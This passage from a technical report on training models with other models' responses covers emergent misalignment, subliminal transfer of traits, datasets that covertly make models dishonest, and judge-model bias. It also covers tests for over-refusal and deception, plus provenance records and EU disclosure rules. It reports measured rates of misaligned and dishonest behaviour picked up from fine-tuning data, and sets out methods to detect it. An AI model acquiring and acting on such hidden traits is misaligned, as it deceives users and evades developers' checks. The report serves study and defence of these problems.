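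The evidence that human text is harmless is weaker than it looks from the first row, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent. After training on the cleaned human pages, about 27% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent, and roughly 8.6% of those were misaligned, compared with 7.5% of coherent answers after training on the model-written pairs. For Gemma 3, the shares were 6.7% with the human pages and 11.5% with the model-written pairs, so the difference remains but is smaller. At a lower learning rate and with half as many human examples, the Gemma models stayed mostly coherent and under 1% of their answers were misaligned. However, even training on the model-written pairs produced only about 2% misaligned answers at that learning rate.

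Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing makes the difference. Their cleaned pages have instructions attached, but a blog post still doesn't read like an assistant's reply. They suggest that training connects a harmful character the model has already learned to the assistant's role, rather than creating a new one, and that text in an assistant's voice does this more efficiently. Testing this would require harmful replies written by people in the style of an assistant. Until someone runs that experiment, developers shouldn't assume that human-written responses are safe.

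### Putting these findings to use

Layout is the easiest trait to check and correct. A developer can count the headings, bullets and bold text in a few hundred of the teacher's responses and expect roughly the same from the student. If the count is too high, the developer can easily add a line to the teacher's system prompt to reduce formatting before the training data is generated.

Bhatia's method can detect opinions in a dataset before any training, by searching for contested topics and classifying the responses. In both datasets, it correctly predicted the direction in which the students' opinions later moved. Since most of the WildChat shift came in the first tenth of training, a short pilot run should also reveal it. An unwanted stance is best corrected in the SFT responses, because ordinary preference pairs are unlikely to correct it later.

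Developers can't rule out subliminal learning by reading the data. The most direct precaution is to use a teacher built on a different base model, although this loses the advantages of training on text close to the student's own. If the student and teacher must share a base model, developers should keep the teacher's system prompt short and assume the student might acquire anything in it.

A single direct question can miss a trait that a student has acquired from its teacher. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned their teacher's animal in stories. They recommend asking everyday questions as well as direct ones, and Zhao and Zhong's results are a reason to test for related traits too. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait in nearly every student without asking any questions, by translating the change in the student's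 parameters into the words it makes more likely. They tested 35 traits, such as animals, colours and art styles, so the method may work less well for a tendency such as flattery.

Side effects that nobody has thought of are the hardest to test for. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They built an automated search for such data and produced 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause one of the eight behaviours they studied. Machine learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets correctly predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, and a frontier model did so in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Because the search deliberately targeted surprising cases, these figures don't show how common such side effects are. Given the model's accuracy, it may help to have a strong model read a sample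 of the data and list possible side effects, then to test a pilot student for each one.

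## Testing a finished dataset and recording its origins

A model trained on another model's responses can seem better than it is, because raters notice style immediately but notice factual errors only if they check. Developers need tests that measure more than style, and a record of how they made each example so that they can trace a bad result to its cause.

### Style that hides errors

In early 2023, several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, an early hybrid dataset. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each response.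 They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about Wikipedia topics, the same training lowered the scores. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

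The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, compared with 83% for a second ChatGPT response. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of responses before training and 98% afterwards. GPT-4's quality ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing people with a judge model did not reveal the problem.

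The drop on Natural Questions probably overstates how much the students forgot. The test counts only exact matches, so a chatty response can contain the right answer and still score zero. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with this kind of test. The last row of the table shows that students can gain accuracy from a teacher when the data concentrates on one skill, and later work on maths confirmed this. The models are long out of date, but the warning about raters still applies.

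Feuer and Hegde found a similar pattern in 2025. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the student taught by Qwen2.5-72B to the one taught by Llama-3.3-70B. Its comments more often included words such as "comprehensive" and "detailed" for the Qwen-taught student, and "lacks" and "misleading" for the Llama-taught one. But the Llama teacher itself beat the Qwen-taught student on 31 of 80 turns and lost on 13, and scored 7.64 on MT-Bench to the student's 6.72.

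Feuer and Hegde credit the Llama teacher's factual accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on the five reversed rankings described earlier. Feuer and Hegde don't report a similar check of the teacher's other 26 wins.

### Judges that favour their own students

A judge model can also be biased towards a particular teacher's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge tends to favour students trained on its own responses or a closely related model's. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained a separate student on each set, and had all three models judge the students against each other.

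In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2, a model trained on GPT-4o's responses beat one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of cases when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was. The two trained models were the same both times, so a developer could have reported either one as the winner by choosing the judge.

Li and colleagues summarise such differences in a preference leakage score:

score = ½ · [ (W₁ − A₁) / A₁ + (W₂ − A₂) / A₂ ]

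W₁ is the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and A₁ is its average win rate across the two judges. W₂ and A₂ are the corresponding values for the second student. Here A₁ is 45.95 and A₂ is 54.05, and the score is 18.4%. For evenly matched students, a score of 20% means changing the judge moves the win rate by 20 percentage points. The table shows the average of the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

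| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with large scores include Gemini. Three people also compared the students' responses to 100 questions, and measured against their judgments, Gemini's verdicts were the most biased towards its own student and Llama's the least. The effect can evidently be large, but three pairs of judges are too few to show how common it is.

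Closer relationships between the teacher and judge caused more bias. With the Mistral students, the average score was 23.6% when the teacher and judge were the same model, and around 20% when the teacher had learned from the judge's responses. It fell to 8.9% when the teacher and judge were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same developer. DPO on the judge's preferences gave only 5.2%, so SFT seems to pass on more of the bias. Maths questions showed the least bias, and subjective tasks such as writing showed more.

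Asking the judge to be fair doesn't solve the problem. The judges were about as accurate as chance at recognising their own students' responses, although a small classifier identified which of three students wrote a response 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included a related student, and measured how much more often its mistakes favoured one side than the other. Warning GPT-4 against bias barely changed this gap, which was 17.8 points without the warning and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the verdicts using a separate set of human-labelled examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

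A better remedy is to use a judge unrelated to any of the teachers. Developers can't always be sure that two models are unrelated, because companies rarely disclose whose responses they trained on. It is safer to use two judges from different developers and have people decide when the judges disagree about which student is better. These people need relevant expertise and time to check facts, or style may sway them, as it did the crowd workers in 2023. Questions with checkable answers don't require a judge, but they can't test advice or tone.

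Preference leakage does not explain every surprising result. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on GPT-4's responses ranked last of seven on benchmarks that normally use GPT-4 as the judge. Leakage should have raised that model's scores, so its poor result is, if anything, more convincing.

### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new dataset works because of its human-written instructions or its teacher. The developer needs four training sets of equal size: human-written and model-written instructions, each answered by teachers A and B. The same base model trains separately on each set, with the same settings. These win rates against a fixed reference model are invented:

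| Instructions | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 62% | 55% |
| Model-written | 58% | 54% |

The human-written instructions add four points with teacher A but only one with teacher B. Switching from teacher B to teacher A adds seven points with human-written instructions and four with model-written ones. A developer who compared only the 62% student with the 54% one could not tell how much of the eight-point difference came from the instructions and how much from the teacher. Several of the comparisons of instruction sources earlier in this report had this problem.

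Datasets with the same number of examples can still differ in response length. One way to test whether length matters is to shorten the longer responses and train again. Feuer and Hegde cut Qwen's responses to be no longer than Llama's, and the student model's average over nine tests barely changed (0.404 against 0.400). Extra length therefore didn't explain Qwen's success as a teacher.

The whole experiment takes little compute if the student model is small. With 25,000 conversations per set and three training runs on each set, it would take about 45 H100-hours at Feuer and Hegde's average rates, including generating the responses. The repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance.

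After choosing a combination, the developer can add or remove one step at a time, such as a written principle, a filter or a round of human editing. Each new student should differ from the previous one in that step alone. For example, if a new filter removes a fifth of the data, the developer should also remove a random fifth of the comparison set.

The test questions should include situations unlike the training data, since students can do well on familiar scenarios and badly elsewhere, as some Claude models did. A simple method is to leave a whole subject, such as housing, out of the training set and test on it afterwards. The developer can also change the form of the task, for example by giving a student trained on single questions about honesty a long conversation in which the user gradually asks for help with a deception, or a software task where lying would be the easiest way to finish.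 The developer still needs to check the test questions for overlap with the training prompts.

### How many comparisons to run

A small test can easily produce a false winner. To tell a true win rate p from 50%, the approximate number of comparisons needed is

n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(p · (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equal students would appear to differ in one experiment out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is about 780.

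The formula counts only decisive comparisons, those with a winner. When Feuer and Hegde compared the Qwen-taught and Llama-taught students, 37.5% of the comparisons were ties. The last column shows how many comparisons a developer would need in total at that tie rate.

| True win rate | Decisive comparisons | All comparisons, with 37.5% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,840 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,250 |
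| 60% | 194 | 310 |

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are barely enough to detect a 55% win rate, even without ties, and MT-Bench's 80 conversations are far too few. The student model that Feuer and Hegde trained on Qwen's responses won 32 turns and lost 18, but two equally good students would produce a gap at least that large about 6.5% of the time.

Each comparison should also use a different instruction. Having three people rate the same two responses makes the verdict on that instruction more reliable, but the ratings still cover only one instruction. So Sencar and colleagues tested significance across their 150 questions, not their 450 expert judgements. The developer should randomise which response appears first, as Gudibande and colleagues did, in case raters favour the first or second response because of its position.

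### Problems that a win rate can miss

An overall win rate can rise while a rare but serious fault gets worse, so some behaviours need their own tests.

For refusals, the developer should test harmful requests alongside harmless ones that sound harmful, and report the two error rates separately. Otherwise, a student that refuses everything could do well on a single safety score. In Gudibande's experiments, students became less toxic as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. A change in refusals may therefore reflect the teacher's policy, which the developer might not share.

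To test the student's opinions, the developer can ask it contested questions like those in *Value Drifts* and count refusals to discuss a subject separately from balanced answers. Questions on which the teacher is known to take a side are worth including.

A student trained on responses such as "I am Qwen" may also learn to identify itself as its teacher. The developer can search the responses for the names of models and companies, then ask the student who made it, in several languages and partway through long conversations. Some prompts should contain a false premise, such as thanking the student as if it were ChatGPT. If 300 varied prompts produce no false claims, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1%.

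The best way to measure factual errors is to ask short questions with known answers. The scoring program should accept a correct answer anywhere in the response, so that it doesn't penalise a chatty style, and a person should check a sample for contradictory answers. The developer should count wrong answers and abstentions separately, and give the base model the same questions with a few worked examples so that it produces answers. A person also needs to check the claims in some longer responses, where a fluent student model can make up more.

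### What to record for each example

If a student fails one of these tests, the developer needs to find the examples that might have caused the failure. That is easy only if the developer has kept a record of each example from the start. The entries below are an invented record for the email to the landlord.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | Chat log and release, conversation number, first message, original wording |
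| Teacher and version | Exact model version, date, numerical precision, temperature and top-p |
| Hidden guiding instructions | Full system prompt, including "mention legal options only if asked" |
| Filters | Each tool's name, version, score and threshold |
| Human edits | Teacher's draft, final text, editor's code and reason for the change |

A model's name alone is not enough to reproduce a response. Feuer and Hegde, for instance, ran their largest teachers at reduced numerical precision. The hidden instructions are the easiest to lose, because developers delete them before training and nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the responses. Those instructions may explain an unexpected opinion or a trait that is never mentioned in the visible text.

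Keeping the text from before and after a human edit is better than using a label such as "human-written", which Sencar and colleagues also applied to lightly edited model drafts. For preference pairs, the record should also include the judge's name, version and instructions. For on-policy distillation, it should also name the model that supplied the token probabilities.

Developers should keep a record of discarded examples too, because selection can introduce a bias that isn't visible in any single remaining example. With these records, a developer who discovers that one version of the teacher model gave bad medical advice can find and replace its responses without rebuilding the dataset. Developers can also use the records to find a user's messages if that user withdraws consent.

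### The European Union's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the required format. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and applies to open models too. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

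The template contains two yes-or-no questions about user data: whether the company trained on people's interactions with the AI model, and whether it trained on data from its other products or services. If the second answer is yes, the company must describe those products in general terms. It must also list the types of data, such as text or images. It doesn't have to state how many users' messages it used or what they were about.

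The company must state whether it trained on synthetic data from another model, including through distillation or AI feedback. It must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and link to their summaries where available. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must give some information, which can include a general description of their training data. These requirements don't cover models used only to clean or enrich data.

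These categories can separate a hybrid dataset's instructions from its responses. If a company downloads WildChat and has a new teacher model answer the instructions, the instructions belong under public datasets and the responses under synthetic data, with nothing to connect them. If it downloads a dataset that already contains a teacher's responses, the whole set belongs under public datasets, where the template doesn't require the teacher's name.

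The company must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type used in training. For a company that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, that threshold is 300 billion tokens, far more than a million ordinary conversations contain. The template also doesn't require the company to disclose the proportions of its sources or the hidden instructions given to a teacher model, and it requires only a narrative description of human-labelled data.

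OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. OpenAI answered "no" to training on interactions with the model itself, presumably because it had no users yet, and "yes" to using data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. For synthetic data, OpenAI named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with unnamed internal and third-party models that may have generated examples for instruction following, reasoning and safety. The summary discloses that earlier OpenAI models generated some of the training data, but not which of them shaped the new model's refusals or opinions.

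*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method that researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla developed for grading these summaries. It uses 242 measures, 14 of them on user data and 28 on synthetic and other data. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack a required one. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Summaries for the Swiss model Apertus and for models from the French company Pleias received some of the highest grades, so fuller summaries are possible.

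According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. A developer who has kept a record for each example can fill in the template's sections on user and synthetic data with little extra work. The developer could also use the template's voluntary comments to publish the guiding instructions and the share of responses from each teacher.
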